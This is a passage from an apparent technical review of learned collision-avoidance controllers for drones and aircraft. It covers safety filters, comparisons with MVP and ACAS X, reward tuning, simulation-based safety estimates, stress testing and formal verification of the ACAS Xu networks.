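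Choosing an escape manoeuvre becomes difficult when there is traffic. If the manoeuvre is to fly straight on, h is d_CPA minus the required separation. Squires, Konda and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers*, point out that two aircraft facing each other then count as unsafe however far apart they are. A barrier based on a steady turn avoids this problem, but it can make two aircraft that would pass safely on the left pass on the right instead, which brings them closer together than they would have come without the filter.

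Squires and colleagues therefore trained a network to supply the barrier. They simulated 50,000 encounters from random starting positions, recorded the smallest distance in each, and trained the network to predict that distance from the starting state. The filter subtracts three standard deviations from the prediction as a safety margin. They then repeated the process with the filter switched on, which enlarged the set of states it treats as safe.

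In simulations of two fixed-wing drones, collisions fell from about 9% of encounters to between 0 and 0.8%. However, the strict guarantee no longer holds because the network sometimes overestimates the distance. Even with the safety margin, this happened in 1 to 2.5% of validation cases during training.

Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, define the barrier in seconds. They use the shortest time in which the intruder, within its limits on speed and acceleration, could reach the ownship by chasing it while the ownship flew straight on. The filter tries to keep this time above a set threshold. A straight-line time to collision is of little use in three dimensions, because two aircraft that both fly straight almost never hit each other, so the time is usually infinite.

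In long simulations, this filter had as little as half the collision rate of a distance-based barrier, and the aircraft made up to twice as much progress along their routes. The exact time takes too long to compute in flight, so a network estimates it for one assumed pursuit strategy. As in the work of Squires and colleagues, learning made the barrier practical but removed the guarantee, which is the main reason to filter actions.

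### When a third aircraft arrives

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* uses an exact barrier, but only for pairs of aircraft. The barrier comes from reachability analysis, which works backwards from all states in which two aircraft are too close to find every state that leads there whatever they do. For two air taxis, this calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and it only has to be done before flight. In the air, each aircraft identifies the neighbour posing the most urgent threat, and the filter makes the smallest change to the learned policy's action that keeps the pair safe.

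The guarantee can fail when a third aircraft is present. The ownship may be able to avoid either of two intruders but not both, because turning away from one leads it into the other. Researchers call this situation a "leaky corner". The developers trained the policy to stay out of leaky corners by switching the filter on halfway through training and penalising aircraft for approaching when more than one other aircraft was nearby.

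They compared three ways of training in simulated air-taxi traffic, with 25 episodes for each. The percentages are the share of recorded data in which aircraft were less than 1,500 ft apart.

| Training | 8 aircraft merging | 16 aircraft crossing |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s, 0.055% | 987 s, 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 s, 0.042% | 781 s, 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s, 0.021% | 661 s, 0.056% |

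The full method gave the shortest average travel times both when routes merged and when they crossed. It more than halved the time aircraft spent too close together at the merge, but hardly changed it at the crossing. Training with the filter alone more than doubled the time spent too close together at the crossing. So a filter that guarantees safety for every pair of aircraft can still leave breaches in dense traffic, and how the policy was trained affects how many.

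The flights with three small drones also support Zongo and Wei's view that a filter can disrupt a policy that never trained with it. The drones finished the course in 13 s with a policy trained alongside the filter, but took 25 s with one trained without it, because the filter kept one drone away from its first waypoint and the drone had to come round again.

### Keeping a checked plan in reserve

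Another design stores a complete escape plan and switches to it when necessary. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses two controllers, either of which can be a neural network. At each step, the main controller proposes an action, and the backup controller extends it into a plan that ends in a permanently safe pattern, such as each aircraft flying a separate circle. A checker simulates the whole plan. If the new plan is safe, it replaces the stored one and the aircraft carry out its first action. If it is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the aircraft carry out the next action from the stored plan.

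The aircraft therefore always have a plan that has passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, provided the first plan is safe and the checker's model covers how the aircraft really move. In one simulation, 15 F-16s had to cross a circle at the same time. Two collided under the neural networks alone, but with the checker the aircraft followed a pattern like a roundabout and stayed 1,500 ft apart.

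The stored plans cover the whole group. An intruder outside the group could do many things. The checker would have to allow for all of them, so it would probably approve far fewer plans.

Switching to a recovery controller too readily wastes time and energy. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes balancing safety and efficiency by learning when to switch. But the switch is then another learned component that needs evidence of safety.

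### Falling back on a conventional table

A filter can also use conventional avoidance logic in place of the learned policy. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this with networks trained to copy the tables of two simplified versions of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They tested the networks on every grid point of the tables and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the system first searches these exceptions and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

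The networks gave the correct advisory at 99.65% of grid points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents. With the exceptions added, the systems match the original tables at every grid point and need about 5 MiB of memory for turns and 223 MiB for climbs and descents. Full-scale ACAS X tables would need considerably more memory. The match is guaranteed only at the grid points. Between them, the systems use the nearest point, while the original logic interpolates.

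A network with high average accuracy still needs the exceptions. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that network copies of the ACAS Xu tables gave the correct advisory in only about 57 to 70% of the states that call for a manoeuvre. Christensen and colleagues could list their networks' errors because the tables supplied a correct answer for every grid point. A policy trained by trial and error has no such reference, so its designers would first have to decide which conventional system to trust and when that system should take over.

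## Do learned controllers avoid conflicts better than conventional methods?

Learned controllers do not consistently avoid conflicts better than conventional methods. In simulation, some have had fewer losses of separation than a conventional method, but mostly in traffic no denser than they trained in, or when the conventional method handled part of the task. Several comparisons also gave the learned and conventional methods different information or allowed them different manoeuvres.

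### The usual rival: Modified Voltage Potential

The conventional method in most of these studies is Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), which treats the predicted positions of two aircraft at closest approach as if they repelled each other. If these positions are closer together than the required separation, MVP finds the shortest displacement that would move the ownship out of the protected circle around the intruder. It then divides this displacement by the time left to closest approach to get the velocity change the ownship needs.

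In the earlier worked example, the ownship flies north and the intruder flies west, both at 13 m/s. At closest approach, in 26.9 s, the intruder will be 70.7 m south-east of the ownship. To increase the separation to 100 m, the ownship's predicted position must move 29.3 m north-west. This takes a velocity change of 1.1 m/s, so the ownship speeds up to 13.8 m/s and turns 3° left.

If the intruder also uses MVP, it calculates the opposite displacement, so it slows to 12.3 m/s and turns slightly left. The drones then pass about 128 m apart. They coordinate without exchanging messages, unlike the two delivery drones that both accelerated and gained nothing.

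With several intruders, MVP adds up the displacements. If one intruder will pass close on the left and another close on the right, the two displacements largely cancel, and the ownship may hardly manoeuvre. In dense traffic, a manoeuvre that solves one conflict can also cause the next. MVP limits this domino effect by keeping manoeuvres small, but it does not account for later conflicts, as researchers hoped a learned policy would.

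### Learned policies against MVP

*Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022) compared MVP with a learned policy in simulated drone traffic over 494 km². The required separation was 50 m horizontally and 15 ft (4.6 m) vertically. The policy received the distance, relative heading, d_CPA and t_CPA of the four nearest drones. Each second, it could turn by up to 15° and change speed by up to 5 m/s. Another version could also climb or descend. The reward was −1 for every loss of separation anywhere in the airspace, with no penalty for detours.

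The researchers trained the policy with 576 drones in the air, then tested it and MVP with 288, 576 and 863 drones, using three half-hour scenarios at each density. When both could change only heading and speed, the learned policy had fewer losses of separation than MVP at the lowest density, about as many at the middle one and more at the highest. Flight times and distances were nearly the same.

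The policy may have done badly at the highest density because it never trained at that density, or because it received data on only four drones. It also always turned the same way, right in one version and left in the other, which can work for two aircraft but works poorly for many.

Although the policy received d_CPA, it responded more to current distance. It kept away from nearby drones that were not in conflict and manoeuvred strongly to avoid head-on traffic that was still far away. Ribeiro and colleagues think this helped at low density. In a later paper, they write that MVP started some manoeuvres too late.

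The learned policy probably did better because it manoeuvred harder, or because it kept clear of drones before a change of course could create a conflict. Late detection by MVP is unlikely to be the reason. MVP had a look-ahead time of 300 s, so two drones approaching head-on at 15 m/s each would be 9 km apart when it first reacted, whereas the four nearest drones are typically within about 1.5 km at the lowest density.

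Groot and colleagues (2023) found clearer evidence that a learned controller can prevent losses of separation. Their drones climbed and descended through layers of cruising traffic, at about 55 aircraft per square kilometre (the paper appears to have swapped its two units). The separation limits were 50 m horizontally and 7.62 m vertically. They trained four policies with different permitted manoeuvres and compared each with MVP under the same restrictions. The policy that controlled horizontal speed and heading had fewer losses of separation than MVP.

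MVP was still better at resolving conflicts. Only 0.15% of its conflicts ended in a loss of separation, compared with 0.33% for the learned policy. To have fewer losses of separation overall, the learned policy must have had fewer than half as many conflicts. It could prevent conflicts because it was free to act at any time, whereas MVP acted only once a conflict existed.

This result comes from easy traffic, because only about 5% of the aircraft avoided others. Groot and colleagues do not state how many test flights they ran. The policy that could also change vertical speed did worse than the one limited to speed and heading, probably because training settled on a poor solution.

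### Letting learning set MVP's parameters

*Determining Optimal Conflict Avoidance Manoeuvres At High Densities With Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2020) describes a hybrid controller that keeps MVP's geometry but uses a learned policy to choose its settings. The policy selects a look-ahead time of up to 300 s and one of four combinations of speed, heading and altitude changes. Its only input is the number of intruders in each of four directions.

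In *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the same researchers gave the policy the same inputs as their fully learned controller and let it look as far as 600 s ahead. The table compares each controller with ordinary MVP, with three test scenarios at each density.

| Controller | Drones per km² | Required horizontal separation | Losses of separation compared with MVP |
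|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, 2020 | 0.35 / 0.43 / 0.52 | 400 m | fewer / fewer / more |
| Fully learned, 2022 (heading and speed) | 0.58 / 1.17 / 1.75 | 50 m | fewer / similar / more |
| Hybrid, 2022 | 0.58 / 1.17 / 1.75 | 50 m | fewer / fewer / fewer |

The densities in the 2020 study cannot be compared with those in the other two. A circle with a 400 m radius covers 64 times the area of one with a 50 m radius, so the 2020 traffic was more crowded relative to the space each drone needed.

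The 2022 hybrid was the only one of the three to beat MVP at a higher traffic density than it was trained on. When it could change altitude, it used heading, speed and altitude in about half of cases, with an average look-ahead of 137 s. In most of the others, it used only heading and speed and looked 512 s ahead. It therefore handled distant conflicts with small horizontal changes and kept climbs and descents mainly for urgent ones. A climb works well as long as most other drones stay at the original altitude.

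When Ribeiro and colleagues gave ordinary MVP the policy's average look-ahead times, its results did not improve. The benefit therefore came from varying the settings. A short rule might be able to reproduce the same pattern, but the researchers did not test one.

The hybrid also had considerably more conflicts than MVP, and its flights covered more distance and took more time. Its remaining losses of separation were slightly more severe on average, probably because it had mostly prevented the mild ones. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much delay and battery use matter to the operator, and neither was included in the reward.

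### Learning a correction to an existing policy

Li and colleagues also kept a conventional method, the precomputed table described earlier, and trained a neural network to correct it. The aircraft chose the action with the highest combined value:

combined value = (1 − w) × table value + w × correction

Here w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The table handles each pair of aircraft, so the network only has to learn what changes when several are close together. The correction made the controller turn less readily. In some situations with four aircraft, the table ordered a turn but the corrected controller let the aircraft continue to its destination. The corrected controller still ordered strong turns when intruders came closer.

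The simulated airspace was 10 km by 10 km, and each run lasted 5,000 s. An NMAC was any pass within 150 m. The apparent size of the improvement depends heavily on the choice of rival, as these results at the highest density (60 take-offs per square kilometre per hour) show:

| Controller | NMACs per 1,000 flight hours | Route length compared with the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Table, all intruders | 92.3 | 7.7 times |
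| Table, nearest intruder only | 29.0 | 1.3 times |
| Table with correction, four nearest | 17.4 | 1.6 times |

The correction led to 81% fewer NMACs than the table that considers all intruders. It led to 40% fewer than the table that considers only the nearest intruder, and made routes about 25% longer. The second comparison is more informative because the all-intruder table was worse than no avoidance system at this density.

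At lower densities, the all-intruder table is the stronger baseline. Compared with it, the correction clearly reduced NMACs only at the lowest density tested. At densities of 10, 20 and 40, the differences were small compared with their margins of error. The correction did shorten routes at a density of 40, from 3.1 to 1.4 times the direct distance. The network received the direction and distance of the destination and the table did not, which may explain some of that gain.

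### Fleets that follow different policies

Brittain and colleagues compared their attention-based air-taxi controller mainly with another learned controller. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) compares a similar attention-based policy with written rules. Two fleets of ten delivery drones shared four routes, each about 10 km long, with two merges and a crossing. Both the policy and the rules could change only the drones' speed, and any pass within 100 m counted as an NMAC.

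In some tests, one fleet had faster drones with longer-range sensors. The table gives averages over 300 test episodes.

| Fleet A + fleet B | Drones | NMACs per episode | Flight time, A / B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rules + rules | A faster | 0.77 | 5.88 / 7.13 |
| learned + learned | A faster | 0.22 | 7.23 / 8.94 |
| learned + rules | A faster | 0.006 | 6.58 / 7.60 |
| rules + rules | same | 0.53 | 5.05 / 5.05 |
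| learned + learned | same | 0.30 | 7.42 / 7.54 |
| learned + rules | same | 0.14 | 5.46 / 5.02 |

Two learned fleets had 71% fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than two rule-based fleets when the drones differed, and 43% fewer when they were the same. But the learned fleets also flew more slowly, and with identical drones their flights took almost 50% longer. More cautious rules might have achieved some of the same reduction in NMACs with the same delay, so the result does not show that learned policies are safer than rules for a given delay.

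Pairing a learned fleet with a rule-based one avoided conflicts best. With unequal drones, this averaged 0.006 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode, or about two in 300 episodes. The researchers call these pairings less efficient because they earned a lower reward, which includes small penalties for speed changes, but their flights were faster than those of two learned fleets.

A likely reason for the low NMAC rate is that the rules stayed the same throughout training, so the learned policy could adapt to predictable behavior. When both fleets were learning, each had to adapt to a policy that kept changing. Every learned fleet trained alongside the fleet it later met in the tests, so the results don't show what would happen if it encountered an unfamiliar policy, such as that of a company new to the market.

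The advantage of the fleet with stronger drones probably comes mostly from the drones themselves. The weaker fleet took 24% longer than the stronger one when both used learned controllers, and 21% longer when both used rule-based ones.

### How the reward changes the result

In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) show how much a comparison can depend on the reward. Their policy chooses turns and climbs together, and its reward has four penalties: for an NMAC, for each update with an active alert, for reversing a manoeuvre and for ending an alert. They fixed the NMAC penalty at 1 and searched for better values for the other three.

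The original alert penalty was 0.01 per update. Ignoring the other penalties, an alert that lasts ten updates incurs a total penalty of 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than 10 percentage points. The search reduced the alert penalty to 0.0007, which lowers this threshold to 0.7 points, so training with the new value favors alerting for much smaller risks.

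Cone and colleagues tried 147 settings to find these values. They picked some by hand and the rest with a statistical model that predicts which setting is worth trying next. The final test used 50,000 simulated encounters with one intruder each, and half of these encounters would have ended in an NMAC without avoidance. The NMAC limits were presumably those for crewed aircraft.

| Controller | Encounters with an NMAC | With an alert | With a reversal |
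|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, original reward | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Learned, tuned reward | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning reduced NMACs by 61% and increased alerts by 35%. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones, was still better on all three measures. It had about 49 NMACs against the tuned policy's 120, a difference too large to be chance. The tuned policy's results may be slightly too favorable, because the final test reused the encounters from the search.

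Comparing the systems on one measure or at one setting would be misleading. The policy with the original reward alerted less often than ACAS Xu but had six times as many NMACs. A better comparison would train the learned policy with many different penalties, do the same for the conventional system, and compare NMACs at equal alert rates.

The result of a single training run can also be unrepresentative. Cone and colleagues trained three policies for each setting and kept the best. With one setting, three runs that differed only in their random numbers produced policies that alerted in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. The researchers eventually chose a setting whose three policies behaved fairly similarly.

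Penalising conflicts may not prevent losses of separation. In their 2020 study, Ribeiro and colleagues trained one hybrid with a penalty only for losses of separation, and another with a penalty of 1,000 for each loss and 1 for each conflict. The second hybrid had fewer conflicts but more losses. About 80% of its manoeuvres included a change of altitude, which spread the drones over many altitudes and made later conflicts harder to solve. Some extra conflicts may be useful with MVP, because the resulting manoeuvres spread traffic into empty airspace.

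### How fair were the comparisons?

The Delft researchers did tune MVP, choosing its 300 s look-ahead because it worked best in their simulator. In the 2022 hybrid study, they selected it on the same 16 scenarios they used for training. MVP could also respond to every conflict within those 300 s, while the fully learned policy had data on only four drones. The learned policy's poor results at high density may therefore be due more to its limited inputs than to reinforcement learning itself.

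A look-ahead of 300 s is realistic only with exact data and straight routes. Over that time, a velocity error of 1 m/s produces a position error of 300 m, six times the required separation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that shorter look-ahead times would probably be better under uncertainty, but they did not test either method with noisy positions. Noise might hurt MVP more than a policy that reacts mainly to current distance, but the policy might also depend on exact data.

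The permitted manoeuvres sometimes differed as well. The 2020 hybrid could climb and descend, but the ordinary MVP it was compared with could not. This was a reasonable baseline, because the researchers had found that MVP's best fixed setting was horizontal manoeuvres. About 99% of the hybrid's manoeuvres were also horizontal, with a look-ahead of nearly 300 s, so its advantage must have come from small adjustments and a few quick climbs or descents. Three scenarios per density are not many for measuring such an effect.

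Another problem is that learned controllers can be compared with weak conventional methods. The mixed-fleet researchers argue that the rules in the earlier air-taxi study by Chen and colleagues made rule-based control look worse than it is. The mixed-fleet study's rules also account for traffic on merging and crossing routes, each drone's distance to the next waypoint, and the nearest drone behind. The learned policy received no data about drones behind it, so the rules had an advantage in this respect.

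Some studies don't compare the learned controller with a conventional method. In the NASA report *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 150 encounters between two drones. Both drones start 4 km from the conflict and fly at 20 m/s. Only the ownship manoeuvres, by turning up to 45° either side of its original heading, and it should resolve the conflict at least one minute before the predicted collision. The reward also penalises energy use. The share of resolved conflicts rose during training, both in these encounters and in 100 others used for validation, but the policy was still improving after 50 passes through the training set.

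In one encounter from the end of training, the ownship turned 35° left, then 57° right, then 22° left to head back toward its destination. When two drones are on a collision course at right angles, a turn of 2 or 3° three minutes ahead is enough for them to miss each other by 100 m. Yarramreddy and colleagues present their results as a check that the simulation and training work together. Running MVP on the same 100 validation encounters would show whether the learned policy's much larger turns have any benefit.

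## How can a learned policy be shown to be safe enough to certify?

A neural network has too many possible inputs to test them all. Developers can instead estimate how often a policy fails in simulation, search for its most likely failures, and prove that it never makes certain bad decisions. All this evidence depends on assumptions about traffic and sensors, which a regulator has to accept along with the results.

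### How many runs without a failure are enough?

Suppose a policy fails in each simulated run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is larger than about 3/n, this probability is below 5%, so n clean runs show with 95% confidence that

failure rate < 3/n

The vertiport policy of Waltz and colleagues had no accidents in 180 runs after they added the entry check. This shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1.7% of such runs end in an accident. To show a failure rate below one in a billion, the developers would need about 3 billion runs without a failure. If one run failed, they would need about 4.7 billion runs, almost 60% more.

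For a small network, 3 billion runs take a lot of computing but are possible. If a decision takes 1 ms and an encounter lasts 50 s with one decision per second, the network needs 50 ms per encounter. Ignoring the rest of the simulation, 3 billion encounters take about five years on one processor, or two days on a thousand. The language model described earlier takes 0.2 s per decision and would need about 950 years on one machine.

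A relative standard is much easier to test. Suppose every test encounter would end in an NMAC without the avoidance system, so that the risk ratio is the share that still do with it. Nine encounters with no NMAC would then be enough to show that the ratio is below 0.30, the limit in ASTM F3442. However, nine encounters are too few to be a fair sample of real traffic, and the formula does not account for this.

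The result also applies only to the policy tested. In the reward experiments by Cone and colleagues, even policies trained with the same settings differed widely in how often they alerted. Each retrained network therefore needs its own clean runs, on encounters its developers have not used to tune it.

### Importance sampling

Plain simulation spends most of its time on encounters that were never dangerous. Importance sampling, one of the methods that Katz and colleagues describe, makes dangerous encounters more common and then corrects for having done so. Each simulated encounter x gets a weight

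w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is its probability in the realistic encounter model and q(x) its probability in the altered one. The estimated NMAC probability is the total weight of the encounters that ended in an NMAC, divided by the number of encounters simulated.

Suppose the intruder turns towards the ownship at the last moment in one of 10,000 encounters, and 1% of these turns end in an NMAC. If nothing else causes NMACs, the true rate is one in a million encounters, and a plain simulation needs 500 million encounters to produce about 500 NMACs. If the simulation instead makes the intruder turn in half of all encounters, each encounter with a turn gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Of 100,000 encounters, 50,000 include a turn, and about 500 of those end in an NMAC. The estimated rate is 500 × 0.0002 / 100,000, or one in a million, from 5,000 times fewer encounters.

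The designer has to guess which encounters are dangerous. If the policy also fails in a situation that the altered model makes rarer, the simulation may never produce that failure, and the estimate will be too low. The cross-entropy method reduces the guesswork by simulating a batch of encounters, keeping those that came closest to an NMAC, fitting the altered model to them and repeating.

However, no choice of q can correct an error in p. If intruders actually turn at the last moment in one of 1,000 encounters, the true NMAC rate in the example is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

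The encounter models that Katz and colleagues describe usually consist of two Bayesian networks, which are statistical models of how variables depend on one another. One generates the starting positions and speeds, and the other the changes from each moment to the next. The model generates both flight paths together for aircraft in contact with air traffic control, because controllers' instructions link them, and separately for aircraft that avoid each other by sight. When a new type of aircraft has too little recorded traffic to fit such a model, the model's designers have to rely on expert judgement.

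The choice of simulated encounters can greatly change a safety estimate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports FAA figures for TCAS and a late prototype of ACAS Xa on three sets of simulated encounters. The prototype had 17% fewer NMACs than TCAS in the largest set, 20% fewer in the second and 54% fewer in the smallest. Its NMAC rate ranged from 0.017% to 1.9% of encounters, a factor of more than 100. Even the smallest set had 100,000 encounters, so chance does not explain the difference.

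An additional problem with learned policies is that developers often test them in the simulator used for training. If simulated intruders never turn late, the policy is neither trained nor tested on late turns. A second simulator, built by other people from other data, would be a better test.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way in which a system can fail. It uses reinforcement learning too, but here the learner is an adversary that controls the disturbances, such as an intruder's turns and climbs. It looks for the sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, x₂, … that ends in an NMAC and has the highest value of

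p(x₀) × p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …

where each probability also depends on the situation at that moment. The adversary's reward has three parts:

- log p(x) for each disturbance, so that likely disturbances cost less than unlikely ones
- a bonus if the run ends in an NMAC
- a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft if it does not

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward favours the most likely failure. The distance penalty lets the adversary learn from attempts that nearly cause a failure.

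The researchers tested a prototype of ACAS Xa that the FAA had supplied as a compiled program, with its internal state hidden. Their search therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search could replay a promising beginning and try different continuations. A learned policy could go through the same test without its developers having to explain how it works.

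In the simulations, all aircraft had ACAS Xa and perfect sensors. Pilots followed every advisory, after a delay of 5 s for the first and 3 s for later ones. The search found an NMAC from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. These are not failure rates, because the starting situations were chosen to be likely to lead to an NMAC and the search tried 1,000 or 2,000 continuations of each to find one that did.

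Most of the two-aircraft failures had several causes. In one encounter, the aircraft swapped altitudes while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory to climb, so that pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. Other encounters involved unusually fast turns, sudden climbs or descents towards the other aircraft, and pilots who first manoeuvred against the advisory. The researchers considered many of these cases extremely unlikely in real operations. An earlier alert would help with some sudden manoeuvres, but it would also cause more unnecessary alerts.

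The encounters with three aircraft produced a more useful finding. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and sometimes each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. An aircraft in that position normally stays level and lets the others go around it. When all three stayed level, they closed on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

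The researchers also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not:

| System that fails | System that succeeds | Starting situations searched | NMACs found | Situations they came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 2,700 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 2,700 | 39 | 22 |

ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its advisory just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, and because pilots responded late, each manoeuvre brought the aircraft closer together again. A developer could compare two versions of a learned policy in the same way to find encounters that the old version handled and the new one does not.

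With the same computing time, random simulation found no NMACs in the two-aircraft encounters. A search for failures can find some, but it does not prove that a system is safe or measure how often a failure happens.

### Stress tests with wrong positions

The ACAS Xa tests left out sensor errors, but the method could include them as disturbances. This would address a weakness of the adversarial training described earlier, in which the adversary chose errors that made traffic look dangerous. A stress-testing adversary gets its bonus only for a real NMAC, so its reward favors errors that hide an impending one.

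The result would depend heavily on how the simulator models errors over time. In the crossing example, the conflict disappears from the data if one drone's reported position is 60 m too far forward and the other's is 60 m too far back. Suppose position errors along each route follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 m, and the adversary has to hide the conflict for 10 s. If the errors are independent every second, the required sequence is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ times as likely as one with no errors. If each error stays constant for the whole 10 s, it is 0.018 times as likely. A hidden conflict therefore looks practically impossible with independent errors, but like something that will happen in service with constant ones. Errors caused by signals reflecting off buildings are closer to the constant case.

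### The ACAS Xu networks

Simulation and stress testing examine individual encounters, while formal verification can cover every input in a given range. Researchers have practised formal verification for years on a set of networks made from ACAS Xu tables.

These networks were designed to save memory. There are 45, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network receives the range, the bearing, the relative heading and the two speeds. It has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,300 parameters, so at four bytes each, the parameters of all 45 networks fit into about 2.4 MB, compared with about 300 MB for the early ACAS X table for climbs and descents.

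According to *Prophecy* (2025), each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is selected. The networks are research prototypes and not part of the approved ACAS Xa.

A property to verify consists of a range for every input and a condition on the scores. For example, whenever an intruder is 450 to 550 m away, within 3° of straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. A proof covers every situation within these ranges, while even a million tests would leave gaps between the situations tested.

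Each neuron in these networks calculates a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. For any given set of neurons at zero, the whole network is a linear formula and easy to check. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so a verification tool works with bounds instead of checking each combination.

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons:

a = max(0, x − 0.5)

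b = max(0, 0.5 − x)

The property to prove is that a + b never exceeds 0.6. Each neuron can reach 0.5, so the first bound on the sum is 1, which is too loose to prove the property. The tool then splits the input range at 0.5. In the lower half, a is zero and b is at most 0.5. In the upper half, b is zero and a is at most 0.5. The sum therefore never exceeds 0.5, so the property holds. If a tool finds an input that breaks a property, that counterexample shows the property is false.

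### What the tools proved and refuted

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. Three of the 13 tools completed every check within the limit of 116 s each, proving that the property holds in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. When researchers first tried these checks, some took days and others never finished.

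A quarter of the checks thus found a decision that breaks the stated property. This doesn't mean that a quarter of decisions are wrong, since one bad point in a large range is enough to refute a property. A counterexample also doesn't show whether aircraft would ever get into that situation, or whether the next decision would correct the mistake.

Calculating the probability of a violation is one way to judge how much it matters. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) assumes a probability distribution over the inputs and calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe output. In its ACAS Xu tests, an output was unsafe if "clear of conflict" had the lowest score. The bounds were mostly tighter than those from ProbStar, an earlier method. As with importance sampling, the accuracy of the result depends on how realistic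 the assumed distribution is.

A regulator can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but has to trust a tool that reports there are none. On the ACAS Xu checks, three of the 13 tools made a total of 50 errors, by giving wrong answers or failing to supply a valid counterexample, and 46 of these came from one unfinished tool. Ladner and colleagues name having the tools output proofs as a long-term goal. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but an aircraft's computer rounds every result, which can change the decision close to the boundary between two advisories.

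Many learned controllers are larger than these networks, or use attention or memory. The leading tools can handle such designs, but larger networks are still harder to check. On a set of image classifiers chosen to be difficult, the best tool settled only 38 of 60 checks.

Developers also have to decide which properties to check. A policy trained by trial and error has no table to compare it with, so they must write down what it should do in each kind of encounter. *Prophecy* describes a tool that may help by extracting rules about which neuron values inside an ACAS Xu network lead to each advisory. An engineer could then judge whether the rules make sense, although a rule that describes the network correctly may still describe unsafe behaviour.

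### From one decision to a whole encounter

A policy can make an acceptable decision every second and still fail to keep aircraft far enough apart. Suppose a tool has proved that a delivery drone never keeps its speed constant when the predicted miss distance is below 100 m. A policy that alternates between speeding up and slowing down each second would meet this requirement, but in the crossing example, where the drones would otherwise pass 42 m apart, it would still let them pass less than 60 m apart.

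A proof about the whole encounter also needs a model of how the aircraft move. One method starts with a set of possible situations, calculates every situation that could follow one second later, and repeats this until the aircraft have passed. The number of cases grows quickly, with five possible advisories at each of 20 decisions giving about 95 trillion sequences. Tools therefore merge similar cases into larger sets, but these also include situations that could never occur, some of which may be collisions.

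The alternative is to prove that no single step can lead from safety into danger. A second network, called a safety certificate, labels each situation as safe or unsafe, much like the barrier functions in run-time filters. The tool must then prove that no situation labelled safe breaks the separation limit, and that from any such situation the policy's next action always leads to another one labelled safe. If both hold, aircraft that start in a situation labelled safe stay safe for as long as they move as the model assumes.

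The 2026 competition included 12 checks of this kind on ordinary control tasks, with the motion model and policy built into the network. Three tools settled all of them, proving six and refuting six. The tasks had two to six state variables, and an encounter between two aircraft at the same altitude needs five. A second intruder adds four, and a policy with memory adds its whole hidden state.

The model must also limit what the intruder can do. If it allows the sudden manoeuvres found in stress testing, it may be impossible to prove any avoidance system safe, but if it excludes them, the proof doesn't apply when a pilot makes one. Katz and colleagues cite several formal studies of whole avoidance systems, including some that combine continuous flight with discrete advisories. All such proofs need assumptions about what the intruder can do.

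### Proofs with sensor error

Sensor error enlarges the range of inputs that a proof has to cover. If the policy must never choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is actually within 550 m, and the reported range can be 50 m too high, the property has to hold for reported ranges up to 600 m.

Verification can show that a policy is safe for all position errors up to some limit, but if that limit is large, the policy will fly too inefficiently to be practical. If two drones' reported positions can each be wrong by 60 m along both axes, their relative position can be wrong by 120 m along each. This is more than the required separation of 100 m, so a policy that passed the check would have to manoeuvre for many aircraft that were no threat.

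A system that averages over a belief state, as ACAS X does, needs a different check. Suppose the network gives these scores, of which the lowest wins:

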